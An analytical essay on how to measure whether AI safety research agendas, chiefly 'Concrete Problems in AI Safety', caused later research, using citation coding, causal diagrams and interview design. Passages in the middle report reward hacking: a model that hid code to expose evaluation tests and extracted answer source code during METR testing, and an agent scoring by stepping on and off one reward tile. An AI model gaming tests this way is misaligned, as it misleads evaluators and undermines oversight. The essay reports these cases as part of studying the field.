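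Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, tested which works models cite when they replace a missing sentence in a paper. They took 1,746 papers from three leading 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave six models the neighbouring sentences, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works cited in the missing sentence. Each model then had to write a replacement citing the same number of real papers. The models chose older works, with between 1.3 and 4.5 times as many citations as the human authors' choices. Human authors also chose more heavily cited works when they only needed background. The works they cited in passing averaged about 670 citations, compared with 322 for works they contrasted with their own. These results suggest that a ten-year-old list with thousands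 of citations is the kind of work likely to be cited as background.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers could match only 40% to 82% of the models' references to a bibliographic database, compared with 87% of the human ones, and they dropped the rest, some of which the models had made up. The 2025 papers also came out after the models' training data ended, so a model working from memory would not know the newest work that human authors cited, which tends to have few citations. Models that can search the literature might choose differently. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) is more equivocal. It found that models asked to recommend key literature in fields such as AI preferred highly cited works to less cited ones, but that their picks generally had fewer citations than the works that really were important.

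*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which papers AI models cite when signs of fame are removed. The study used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. It kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from three companies wrote short reviews and position pieces, each citing at most ten papers from a random selection of 30. The most popular tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, whereas random choice would have given them 15.6%, and models from different companies largely agreed on the favourites. Eight human experts did some of the same tasks and showed no such concentration, although one of them did most of that work.

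This experiment is relevant to agendas because the models agreed with each other. If many unconnected authors accept suggestions from models that tend to suggest the same papers, citations that look like separate judgments of a work's importance are closer to a single judgment repeated. The experiment can't show that models prefer famous papers, since the researchers left out both obscure and canonical work.

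Published papers, however, don't yet show the expected shift. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of model-written text in the abstracts of about 2.1 million preprints, and compared authors' references before and after they apparently began using models. Relative to other authors, adopters then cited work that was about four and a half months newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact. The data end in June 2024, and the researchers say they cannot establish cause. They also think models had so far mattered most for writing, so many adopters may have used them for prose but chosen their own references.

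The two kinds of result are compatible, because Liu and colleagues measured what models propose when nobody checks, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured what authors publish. None of these studies covered research agendas. Models are plausibly suggesting more of the framing citations in recent papers, but that can't explain how "Concrete Problems" became famous, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.

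### When framing makes a difference

An agenda cited only as framing may still have affected the project. Suppose the funder would have rejected the speech proposal as routine engineering without a well-known list connecting it to safety, and the researcher had no other source of money. Then the project exists because of the list, even though the question and the method were the researcher's own. If the carmaker would have paid for the same work a year later, the list only made the project happen sooner. If the project would have been funded on time anyway, the list changed only how it was described.

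Workshop acceptance is different because it comes after the research is finished. The list may still affect whether the researcher publishes the paper and who reads it, and through those readers it may affect later research. A researcher who expects such readers might also finish a paper they would otherwise have abandoned. In that case, the list comes closer to affecting whether the paper exists.

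Surveys of authors would tend to miss all of this. If asked how much "Concrete Problems" influenced the paper's research choices, the speech researcher could truthfully answer "very minor", even if the funder said yes because of the list.

A proposal may also benefit from the list without citing it, because a panel member who knows the list may favor work on distributional shift. Citing the list may also have no effect. Fong and Wilhite note that there is little systematic evidence that padding a reference list sways editors, and that authors do it because they believe it works.

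Amodei and colleagues seem to have wanted to make the subject more respectable. They wrote that discussing extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents could lead to unnecessarily speculative debates, and that it was usually more productive to treat accidents as practical problems in modern machine learning. A paper from Google Brain and OpenAI could have helped someone in 2016 who already wanted to study reward hacking but feared that colleagues would find it eccentric. Researchers working on speech recognition did not need that help. If so, the list's legitimacy mattered most for the problems with the least earlier work, whereas framing citations are easiest to add where plenty of work already existed. A citation in a 2017 paper on reward hacking would then be better evidence of a legitimacy effect than one in a paper on noisy speech. This argument rests on plausibility, and testing it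 would require evidence from funding decisions or testimony from the people involved.

If citing the list wins funding for the speech project, it can also displace other safety research, because a funder with a fixed budget then has to turn down another proposal.

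## When the agenda and the research have the same cause

The speech researcher planned a project for reasons unrelated to the 2016 list. Other papers are closely connected to the agenda they cite, but only because the two have a common cause. Suppose a laboratory releases a system that learns to play video games, and people notice that it exploits glitches to run up its score. Some of them start research on preventing this. Others write a list of open problems that includes glitch exploitation. The list comes out first, because describing a problem takes less time than solving it, and the research papers cite it. The papers match the list in topic and come out after it, but the researchers were responding to the new system and would have written them without the list.

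The research may also come before the agenda, which then records it. Someone writing an agenda might ask colleagues what they are working on and write down the answers. When the colleagues publish a year later, they cite the agenda that their own research influenced.

In the diagram, arrows run from cause to effect.

```
Influence:      agenda ──> research ──> paper citing the agenda

Common cause:   new capability ──> agenda
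                new capability ──> research ──> paper citing the agenda

Reverse order:  research under way ──> agenda
                research under way ──> paper citing the agenda
```

In all three cases, the agenda was published first and the paper cites it, so neither fact helps to tell the cases apart. Knowing when the research began and what prompted it would help.

A common cause can make an agenda look influential when the agenda has no effect. Suppose a new capability has made 20 of 100 research topics urgent. An agenda lists 15 of these because they are urgent, along with five of the other 80. Over the next few years, research grows in 60% of the urgent topics and 20% of the rest, whether or not the agenda lists them.

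| | Listed topics | Listed topics that grow | Unlisted topics | Unlisted topics that grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New capability | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| No new capability | 5 | 1 | 75 | 15 |
| All topics | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 18 (22.5%) |

Listed topics are more than twice as likely to grow, although the list did nothing. The difference disappears within each of the first two rows. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this pattern in *The Direction of Time* (1956), where he wrote that a common cause "screens off" its effects from each other:

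P(growth | new capability, listed) = P(growth | new capability, not listed)

If someone already knows that a topic has a new capability behind it, learning that the agenda lists the topic doesn't help them predict research on it. With real agendas, the hard part is knowing which topics have a new capability behind them.

### How the 2016 list came together

In the video *Building Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei says "Concrete Problems" was partly a way to put off another project. He and Chris Olah also wanted to write down some open problems in AI safety, which people usually discussed in abstract terms, and connect them to the machine learning of the time.

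Another co-founder then calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously, so the aim was to collect problems that researchers agreed were reasonable, which "often already existed in literature", and to find credible authors at several institutions. The speaker talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. The speaker is probably Olah. Transcripts of the video don't name the speakers, but Amodei had just said that Olah knew the story, and Olah worked at Brain.

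If this account is right, the authors chose problems partly because other researchers already accepted them. That is a sensible way to win support, but it weakens the case that the list caused the research that followed. If 20 people at a leading laboratory find a problem reasonable, some of them, or people like them, might well have worked on it anyway.

The speakers are recalling events from at least seven years earlier, since they also discuss a visit to the White House in 2023. The co-founders also have some interest in making the paper sound important. But the remark about existing literature makes it sound less original, and the same speaker adds that the list didn't really have the right problems. These admissions are easier to believe because they go against that interest. The remark about existing literature also agrees with what Olah wrote when the list came out.

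The paper's own references show that two of the problems were being studied well before 2016. On safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Moldovan and Abbeel with "safe exploration" in its title. By 2014 there was enough research for Pecka and Svoboda to write an overview, and García and Fernández published a longer survey in 2015. On distributional shift, the weighting method that would suit the speech project goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and a book on the subject came out in 2009.

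*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments by Jan Leike and colleagues, assigns credit in much the same way. It cites the 2014 overview for safe exploration, the 2009 book for distributional shift, "Concrete Problems" for side effects, and another 2016 work, by Jack Clark and Amodei, for what it calls reward gaming.

### Work that was already going into OpenAI Gym

OpenAI's launch post said that some of the problems were already making their way into Gym, but there was little of this work and it may not have been independent of the list, so it may not be a good example of reverse order. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Gym contained a few safety tasks, on interruptibility and scalable oversight, and all of them used cart-pole, the pole-balancing task that Amodei and colleagues suggest for first experiments on scalable oversight.

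Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the list, wrote the launch post with Greg Brockman, who co-wrote the paper introducing Gym. The scalable oversight tasks most likely came out of the same conversations as the list. The interruptibility task, which concerns whether people can safely stop an agent, probably came from elsewhere. Interruptibility is not one of the five problems, and Amodei and colleagues mention it only in passing, citing a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong.

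Research that began before an agenda came out may therefore still have been influenced by it, if the agenda's authors were sharing drafts or asking colleagues for their views. The 20 conversations at Brain could also have influenced research in this way. Such influence would not count as counterfactual, because it would not have depended on publication.

### When the same people write both

A year after the list, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed how to train an agent when nobody can write down a reward for what they want. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment, and the agent learns to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. If *A* and *B* are the total predicted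 rewards for the two clips, the model assumes that

chance of preferring the first clip = e^*A* ÷ (e^*A* + e^*B*)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is about 73%. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and they needed only about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers later used this approach, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. If an agenda caused the 2017 paper, that would be a strong reason to consider the agenda important.

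The 2017 paper fits "Concrete Problems" so closely that it looks like a response to it. Under scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues propose training a model to predict the reward and using its predictions when the true reward is missing. They suggest starting with simple control tasks and Atari games, then having humans provide the rewards directly, perhaps for robot locomotion. The 2017 experiments include a pendulum, Atari games and simulated robot locomotion, with human contractors giving the feedback.

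But Christiano and Amodei are authors of both papers. Shane Legg of DeepMind, a third author of the 2017 paper, is thanked in the list for detailed feedback. According to a footnote in the list, its discussion of learning from scarce rewards draws heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors, which appeared on the blog where Christiano wrote about AI control. The best explanation of the match is therefore that Christiano and Amodei already had these ideas, put them in the list and then carried them out. They would still have had the ideas and a reason to test them if they had never published the list.

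The 2017 paper's citation of the list doesn't show how close the two are. It appears in the introduction, alongside a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom and a 2016 work by Stuart Russell, as a reference for recent concerns about systems whose objectives differ from human values. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of collecting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues. They describe their main contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning.

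Writing the list may still have helped. In its launch post, OpenAI welcomed the list as a collaboration between institutions and invited readers to propose others, and the 2017 paper has authors from both OpenAI and DeepMind. If some of them met or got used to working together through the list, that would mostly be an effect of writing it, and less of publishing it.

A study can leave out papers that share an author with the agenda, much as Teplitskiy and colleagues excluded self-citations from one of their main figures. This removes the 2017 paper but not papers by the authors' close colleagues, who may have heard the same ideas in conversation. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, one of the two interviewees, both Anthropic founders, says that most of the company's employees had worked together before, and gives "Concrete Problems" as an example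 of the group's earlier safety research. A later Anthropic paper on one of the five problems could come from that shared history even if none of its authors wrote the agenda.

### When a new capability prompts both

The list and the 2017 paper also start from the same advances in AI. Amodei and colleagues begin with recent progress in areas including video games and Go, and Christiano and colleagues begin with recent success in scaling reinforcement learning. Both cite two DeepMind papers, one from 2015 on a system that learned to play Atari games and one from 2016 on a system that mastered Go. These agents made it more pressing to specify what such systems should do, and they made it possible to run experiments that would have failed a few years earlier. The overlap is modest evidence of a common cause, because authors also mention famous results to make a topic sound timely.

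Deep learning could explain both "Concrete Problems" and the growth in AI safety papers since 2016, though *AI Safety for Everyone* only assumes that it contributed to the growth. The review's breakdown of 383 papers is weak evidence that followers of "Concrete Problems" did not produce most of that growth. Of eight types of risk, the most common is noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. Changing data distributions, which correspond to one of the five problems listed in "Concrete Problems", rank second to last, and would probably rank higher if its followers had produced most of the growth. However, the ranking pools papers from all years, and the search terms included words beginning with "robust", which would favour papers about noise.

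Reward hacking is a clearer example, because systems became much better at it after the list came out. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that it might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the time, or that designers could correct it without much harm. Most earlier research on reward hacking was theoretical. They cite, for example, the "delusion box" from a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be earning reward.

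By 2026 reward hacking was interfering with routine testing. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR treats such attempts:

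| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. An evaluator with this problem needs to understand reward hacking, whether or not a research agenda listed it ten years ago.

Researchers who cite the list now also point to recent models as their reason for working on the problem. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, explain that reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning, have brought new and subtler forms of reward hacking. People have mostly found these after the fact, in commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain, so Çağatan and Zhao wanted a controlled setting that produces the behaviour on demand.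 The reports they cite for this are from 2024 and 2025, and one is by METR. Their two citations of "Concrete Problems" are perfunctory and appear alongside other works, one supporting the general point that a reward is often only a proxy for the real goal and the other that nobody can write out everything that counts as safe behaviour.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, gives a similar motivation, including reports by METR and another evaluator, Palisade Research. If the models were the cause, one would expect two teams to respond to the same reports in the same few months. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), on ways to reduce reward hacking, cites both "Concrete Problems" and much newer studies of language models, and the citations can't show which of them prompted the project.

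The list may still have affected Çağatan and Zhao's paper indirectly. They converted *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text that a language model can read and used it as their controlled setting. Several of these environments keep two scores, the reward the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted. In one, the agent is supposed to race around a track and gets reward for crossing arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single tile and had an average hidden score of 12.7, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model completed laps and scored 48.4.

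The 2016 list recommended toy environments for studying side effects and a suite of them for safe exploration, and the gridworlds came out about a year and a half later. If the list prompted the gridworlds, it helped shape the 2026 paper's method, although new models prompted the paper itself. Showing this would take evidence about why Leike and colleagues built the gridworlds, which the 2026 paper's citations of the list don't provide.

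### Influence alongside a shared cause

A shared cause doesn't rule out influence. In the invented example with 100 topics, suppose that listing a topic with a new capability raises the chance that research on it grows from 60% to 80%. Research then grows in 12 of the 15 listed topics with a new capability instead of nine, and in 13 of all 20 listed topics, or 65%. The gap between listed and unlisted topics is now 42.5 percentage points, of which the list causes 15 and the shared cause 27.5. Ignoring the new capability would make the list's effect look almost three times as large as it is, but concluding from the shared cause that the list did nothing would miss three topics that grew because of it.

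In this version, the list has an effect only where a new capability exists, which seems realistic for reward hacking. Before agents could find clever exploits, even an excellent list could not have led to many experiments on such exploits. Once agents could find them, a researcher who remembered the list may have recognised the behaviour sooner, or seen it as one instance of a general problem rather than as a bug to fix.

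The list may have supplied the name "reward hacking". OpenAI's launch post put the term in quotation marks, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect every reader to know it. Some work uses other terms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* has "reward gaming", and METR mostly writes of cheating. But all three of the 2026 papers on the subject have "reward hacking" in their titles. A common name makes related work easier to find, so it could affect more than wording, though somebody else might have supplied an equally good one.

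The list may also have made some research happen earlier. Amodei and colleagues noted that research on reward hacking was mostly theoretical and called for experiments that could induce the problem and test solutions. If that call led to even a few test environments before capable agents arrived, later researchers could start by adapting them, as Çağatan and Zhao did. It is hard to say how much time this saved. Small grid environments don't take long to build, and by 2026 a team that needed some could have made its own.

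The co-founder who doubts that the list had the right problems still considers it a pretty important moment if it is seen as an exercise in building consensus that safety was real and worth taking seriously. If the list did build that consensus, its main effect may have been to make safety research more acceptable, even on topics it never mentioned and among people who never cited it. Counting citations, or papers on the five problems, would then understate its influence. But both this effect and that of deep learning would appear as a general rise in safety research after 2016, so separating them requires an estimate that removes the shared trend.

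There are also reasons to doubt that the list built most of the consensus. The 2015 open letter on AI research priorities already had 8,600 signatures by the time Amodei and colleagues cited it. In the same video, one of Anthropic's co-founders recalls that in 2014 there were things about AI that "you couldn't say", and thinks the field took until about 2022 to get over its aversion to ambitious ideas. The remark was about ambition in general, but another co-founder had just connected ambition to safety, arguing that people worry about safety only if they believe AI could become very powerful. If the aversion lasted until 2022, the list can have removed only part of it. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, so a new capability may have done more to change people's minds.

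People who took part in events can also disagree about who influenced whom. Elsewhere in the conversation, Jack Clark says that other laboratories almost immediately cloned Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Commenters on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a post about the video on the forum LessWrong, questioned this. One had worked on a team that helped start such tests, and remembered them starting at all three leading companies in the summer of 2022. This commenter believed the idea had come from that team, but allowed that it might have come from Anthropic in a way they didn't know about. Another remembered hearing a proposal for the tests in April 2022, and thought the idea was new then. Nobody in the discussion was sure which teams Clark meant.

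## Reading what citing papers say about the agenda

The wording of a published paper stays the same and anyone can check it, whereas participants may remember events differently. Reading what citing papers say about an agenda takes far longer than counting them, but it can at least separate papers that use the agenda from papers that only mention it.

A researcher starts by collecting the citing papers from an index such as Scopus or Google Scholar, then finds every sentence that names the list and gives each one a code:

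- Background: the paper uses the list to support a general statement, for instance that reward hacking is a known problem.
- Acknowledgment: the paper mentions the list or its priorities but takes up none of them.
- Use of method: the paper borrows the procedure by which the authors drew up the list, such as their way of polling experts.
- Acting on an item: the paper tries to answer a question on the list.

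The researcher also separates self-citations, which are papers that share at least one author with the list, because those authors might have had the same ideas and plans without publishing the list.

Researchers have done this with a single work before. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a 2006 study of 328 papers citing the organisational theorist Karl Weick, which contained 578 passages about him, and a 2010 study of 301 papers citing an article by Walsh and Ungson, with 496 passages. At that rate, the papers citing "Concrete Problems" would contain about 6,000 passages. A random sample of 400 papers would be enough to estimate a share of around 8% to within about three percentage points. Many papers mention a work more than once, so the researcher needs a rule for papers whose passages receive different codes. The obvious rule is to give each paper its strongest code, so that a paper acting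 on an item from the list is counted that way even if it also cites the list as background.

No published count of this kind seems to exist for "Concrete Problems" or any other AI safety list. *AI Safety for Everyone* coded 383 papers by the risks they address and the methods they use, not by how they cite an agenda. The closest measurement comes from nutrition research.

### Twenty-one lists in nutrition

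Health researchers often set priorities through formal exercises in which experts, sometimes with officials or patients, agree on a list of the questions that most deserve funding. In *Uptake and impact of priority setting exercises in nutrition research publications*, Hawwash, Pinxten and colleagues (2021) studied citations to 21 such lists from 1994 to 2018. In April 2019 they found 435 citing papers in Scopus. They dropped 97, including duplicates, letters, book chapters and papers in other languages, and coded the remaining 338.

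| Reason for citing the list | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 217 | 64.2% |
| Acknowledging the list without taking up a question | 78 | 23.1% |
| Using its method | 15 | 4.4% |
| Acting on an item | 28 | 8.3% |

The median list had one citing paper that acted on it. Nine of the 21 lists had none and eight had one, so the other four lists account for 20 of the 28 papers.

Self-citations made up 60 of the 338 papers (17.8%), and all of them cited the list as background or acknowledged it. This is a little surprising, since the people who wrote a list seem the most likely to follow it, as Christiano and Amodei did in 2017 with learning from human feedback. Excluding self-citations raises the share of papers acting on an item to 28 of 278 (10.1%).

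A list's citation count was a poor guide to how many papers acted on it. A 2009 agenda for obesity policy had 51 citations, but only one of the 47 papers that Hawwash and colleagues coded for it acted on an item. A 2013 list on preventing obesity in nurseries and other early education had 20 citations, and five of the 18 coded papers acted on it. As a group, the four most cited lists did slightly better, with 16 of 157 papers (10%) acting on them compared with 12 of 181 (7%) for the rest, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance.

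Hawwash and colleagues conclude that research papers give these lists limited consideration, though most of the list authors who answered their survey believed their work had informed thinking in the field.

### Why 8.3% is not the share that the lists caused

The invented paper on speech recognition in cars cites "Concrete Problems" and reports experiments on distributional shift, so a coder would have to record it as acting on an item, although the researcher had planned the work before reading the list. In nutrition, a coder would make the same mistake if a team already planning a trial in nurseries cited the 2013 list to show that the trial mattered. Coding can't detect a common cause either. If rising childhood obesity prompted both the list and the trial, the published trial would look the same as one that the list had prompted.

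Coders can also miss real influence, since a paper whose topic came from a list may cite the list only in passing or not at all. Hawwash and colleagues note that many authors promoted their lists after publication, and that researchers may have taken up some of the questions without citing the source. They also found that later lists on similar nutrition topics did not cite the earlier ones. Whoever wrote the later lists either didn't know about the earlier ones or saw no need to mention them. It would therefore be unwise to assume that other researchers cite the lists they draw on.

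These errors work in opposite directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than 8.3%. In an invented example, if half of the 28 papers would have existed anyway and the lists prompted one in 20 of the other 310, then the lists caused about 29.5 papers (14 + 15.5), or 8.7% of the total. This is close to the measured share, but more than half of those papers are not among the 28. If the lists prompted only a quarter of the 28 and none of the others, the share would be 2%.

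The 8.3% figure also covers only papers that cite a list, whereas counterfactual influence concerns all research in the field.

### Coding four AI papers

We can try the same codes on papers that cite "Concrete Problems". The four papers here were chosen for their differences, so they can't show how common each use is.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses theories from criminology to study when AI models engage in reward hacking. It cites the list for the statement that people have recognised reward hacking as a practical safety problem "for a decade". This is a background citation, and another early source would have served as well. The paper's stated motivation is that the literature lacks a theory of when and why models cheat, and the paper doesn't credit the list with identifying this gap.

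Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. In a short history of the field, they write that the list "defined a technical research agenda around five problems" and name all five. Since they describe the list but work on none of its problems, the best code is probably acknowledgment, though another coder could reasonably choose background.

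Roytburg and Miller then write that key interventions "emerged" from the agenda, including alignment, control and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). This claim is about the agenda's influence on other people's research, so a coder should not treat it as a sign that the agenda influenced their own study. They also can't test the claim with their data. They analysed co-authorship partly because they consider citations a noisy and imperfect signal of how researchers receive ideas.

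*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, calls the list a "landmark paper". It names the five problems and then discusses negative side effects under a separate heading, using the example of the robot and the vase. The nearest code is use of method, but it fits poorly because the guide borrows the list's categories, not the way they were compiled. A fifth code for using a list as an organising scheme would fit better. The list plausibly influenced the guide, since this part would probably have had different headings without it. That is a content effect on a description of the problems, not on new research into them.

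*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) is the clearest case of a paper acting on an agenda item. Its title nearly repeats the name of the agenda's first problem, and it proposes to address that problem by rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out other tasks later. An agent that smashes a vase loses some of that reward if a later task might need the vase. The paper also cites *AI Safety Gridworlds* and earlier methods for penalising side effects, any of which could have been the immediate starting point.

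Three of this paper's authors, Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, had given detailed feedback on the list before it came out, so they knew about the problem from drafts or conversations and did not need the published version. But none of the list's six authors wrote the paper, so a self-citation test that excludes only papers with shared authors would count it as the work of outsiders who followed the list.

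The criminology paper is hard to code for a different reason. Its sentence about the list is background, but its subject is reward hacking, which is on the list. A coder would choose the first code based on that sentence but the last based on the paper's subject. The same is true of Çağatan and Zhao, whose citations of the list are perfunctory but whose experiments are on reward hacking. *From Rebound to Remedy* and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) both cite the list and are about reducing reward hacking, so they would also count if the coder goes by subject.

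The choice of rule could change the result severalfold, and neither rule is clearly right. Classifying papers by the citing sentence misses people who took their topic from the list but cited it casually, while classifying them by subject counts everyone who works on reward hacking for any reason and knows the standard reference. A careful study would choose the rule in advance, publish the results under both, and have two people code the same papers independently to see how often they agree.

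### Automated labels

Software can do some of this reading. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, trained a classifier to separate important citations from incidental ones. A citation was important if the new paper used or extended the cited work, and incidental if it only mentioned the work as related or compared results with it. An expert labelled 465 citations from computational linguistics papers and judged only 14.6% of them important. Two experts labelled a subset of the citations and agreed on 93.9% of them.

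The classifier used 12 kinds of information, including how often the citing paper mentions the earlier work and in which sections, whether the two papers share an author, whether phrases such as "we follow" appear near the citation, how similar the abstracts are, and how widely cited the earlier work is. At one setting, the classifier found 90% of the important citations, and 65% of those it flagged were important.

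In 1,000 citations with the same share of important ones, 146 would be important. At those two percentages, the classifier would find about 131 of them, miss 15, and also flag about 71 incidental ones. It would flag about 202 in total, 38% more than the true number. That is acceptable for a search engine meant to show readers the most relevant follow-up work, but less so for counting how many papers a list influenced.

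Valenzuela and colleagues also tested each kind of information separately, still requiring the classifier to find 90% of the important citations. When it used only the number of mentions in each section, 37% of the citations it flagged were important. When it used only the similarity of the abstracts, 14% were, which is no better than random guessing. They take this to suggest that researchers working on similar topics do not necessarily influence each other. If that holds for agendas, a paper's fit with one of the five headings is weak evidence that the list shaped it. The sample is small, though, and comes from a single field.

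Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for academic papers, applies a label of this kind to the papers it covers. Its feature description, *Our Product*, defines a "highly influential" citation as one where the cited work had a significant impact on the citing paper. A model assigns the label based on the number of mentions and the text around each one. According to an account by the Semantic Scholar team, published by the biomedical engineering society IEEE EMBS, 40 million of more than 400 million citations have the label, a little under 10%. The help page *What are Highly Influential Citations?* says that the label requires the full text of the citing paper, so some influential citations go unmarked. The page cites the 2015 study for the approach, but the model may have changed since then, and the 65% and 90% may no longer apply.

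Even a perfectly accurate classifier of this type could not measure causation, because it learns from an expert's judgments of a text. The 2021 guide discusses the list's problems at length, so its citation would be a good candidate for the label "important". The 2017 paper on learning from human feedback matches the list's proposals much more closely but cites the list only in passing. Of the features in the 2015 study, shared authorship would be the strongest sign that the 2017 paper's citation is important, but it is also the main reason to doubt that publishing the list made a difference.

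The 2015 definition of importance also fits agendas poorly, because using a work in computational linguistics often means running or rebuilding a program, and an agenda doesn't include one.

A language model could now apply the four codes to thousands of full papers. Roytburg and Miller used one, after a keyword search, to help narrow 102,329 conference papers to the 6,442 that concerned safety or ethics. A count for "Concrete Problems" would then take much less work, and people could check a sample of the results. But the model, like a human coder, would have only the published text to work from.

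### What the rates would give for 3,661 citations

Applying published rates to the 3,661 citations of "Concrete Problems" gives a sense of scale, but the results are only illustrative and can't be quoted as estimates.

| Rate | What it measures | Papers out of 3,661 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | Nutrition papers that acted on an item of the list they cited | 304 |
| 14.6% | Citations in computational linguistics that used or extended the cited work | 535 |
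| 15.6% to 20.6% | Modelled chance that authors report major influence from a work with 1,000 to 10,000 citations | 571 to 754 |

The rows measure different things, so the gap between 304 and 754 is not a range of uncertainty around one quantity. Any of the rates could also be badly wrong for an AI safety list:

- The rate varies a great deal between lists. Among the 21 in nutrition, it ran from zero to 28%, which for "Concrete Problems" would mean anything from no papers to about 1,000.
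- The 3,661 comes from Google Scholar, which counts many documents that Hawwash and colleagues would have left out. If a coder had to drop the same proportion as they did, about 2,845 papers would remain, and 8.3% of those is 236.
- Distributional shift is such a broad item that the AI rate might be much higher without any more influence.
- Acting on a nutrition priority can mean recruiting families and following them for years, and five of the 21 lists came out only three years before the count. Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that a student could start on, and researchers have had ten years to try them.
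- The most cited nutrition list had 57 citations, and the rate may be different for a list with 64 times as many.
- The survey behind the last row asked about ordinary papers in fields other than computer science, and its answers depend on what authors remember.

The nutrition figure for self-citations, 17.8%, clearly doesn't apply to "Concrete Problems", because its six authors would have had to co-write about 650 of the citing papers.

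## Asking the authors, and reading acknowledgments

The researcher who wrote the paper on speech recognition in cars knows that they planned the experiments before finding "Concrete Problems", but readers can't tell this from the paper. An interviewer can ask when the idea arose, what else the researcher considered doing, and whether the project would have gone ahead without the list. Published papers rarely contain this information. Interviews can also uncover projects that nobody funded or finished, which leave no paper.

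Even the researcher can only guess what they would have done without the list. But they have far more information than a coder does, such as whether the carmaker had already agreed to pay.

### What to ask, and in what order

An interviewer should ask where a project came from before mentioning the list, because naming it suggests an answer. If the first question is how "Concrete Problems" influenced the project, a polite respondent will look for some way it did. Teplitskiy and colleagues could hardly avoid naming each reference, since they were asking thousands of authors about particular citations. An interviewer with half an hour can let the author explain how the project began and notice whether the list comes up.

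The questions could run like this, with the list first named in question 4:

1. When did you get the idea for this project, and what prompted it?
2. What else were you thinking of working on at the time?
3. Which papers, people or funders affected your decision?
4. When and how did you first come across "Concrete Problems"?
5. If nobody had published it, would you have done this project at all?
6. If so, would you have started at about the same time?
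7. Would you have asked the same question and used the same method?
8. Who suggested citing the list, and at what stage?

A "no" to question 5 suggests that the agenda affected whether the research was done, a "no" to question 6 suggests that it affected when, and a "no" to question 7 suggests that it affected the content. If the author answers "yes" to all three, the only remaining possible effect is on the wording. The speech researcher would probably do so, unless the funding depended on the list, which is why question 3 asks about funders as well as papers.

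### How researchers in other fields have asked

Economists often treat a citation from one patent to another as a sign that knowledge passed between the inventors. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Patent Citations* (2000), Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Fogarty tested this by asking inventors about an earlier patent that their own patent cited and, as a placebo, a similar one that it did not cite. Inventors reported more contact with the cited work than with the placebos, but for many citations they remembered no contact.

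An interviewer could usefully copy the placebo by asking questions 4 to 7 again about an agenda of similar age that the paper doesn't cite. Suppose 40% of authors say that "Concrete Problems" changed their question or method, and 30% say the same of the uncited agenda. Much of the reported influence would then be politeness, or a general feeling that such documents matter. The gap of ten percentage points could still underestimate the influence of "Concrete Problems", since an agenda can influence people who don't cite it.

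Tahamtan and Bornmann describe several interview studies of citing. In 2014, Milard asked 32 French chemists about the history of one paper each, including its origin and its relation to the works it cited. The chemists knew about three quarters of the people they had cited, though they had included only 20 of the papers' 1,410 references for purely social reasons. If AI safety researchers are as well connected, many may have heard an agenda's ideas from its authors, so question 4 asks how they came across the list as well as when.

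Harwood's small 2009 study asked six computer scientists and six sociologists what each citation in a recent publication was for. In computer science, the most common function was to direct readers to further sources (26%), while building on the cited work's methods or ideas accounted for 6.7%. More than half of the citations had several functions, so an author asked "Why did you cite this?" may give a true answer that leaves out the function that matters. Harwood also asked about what citations do in the text rather than how the project began.

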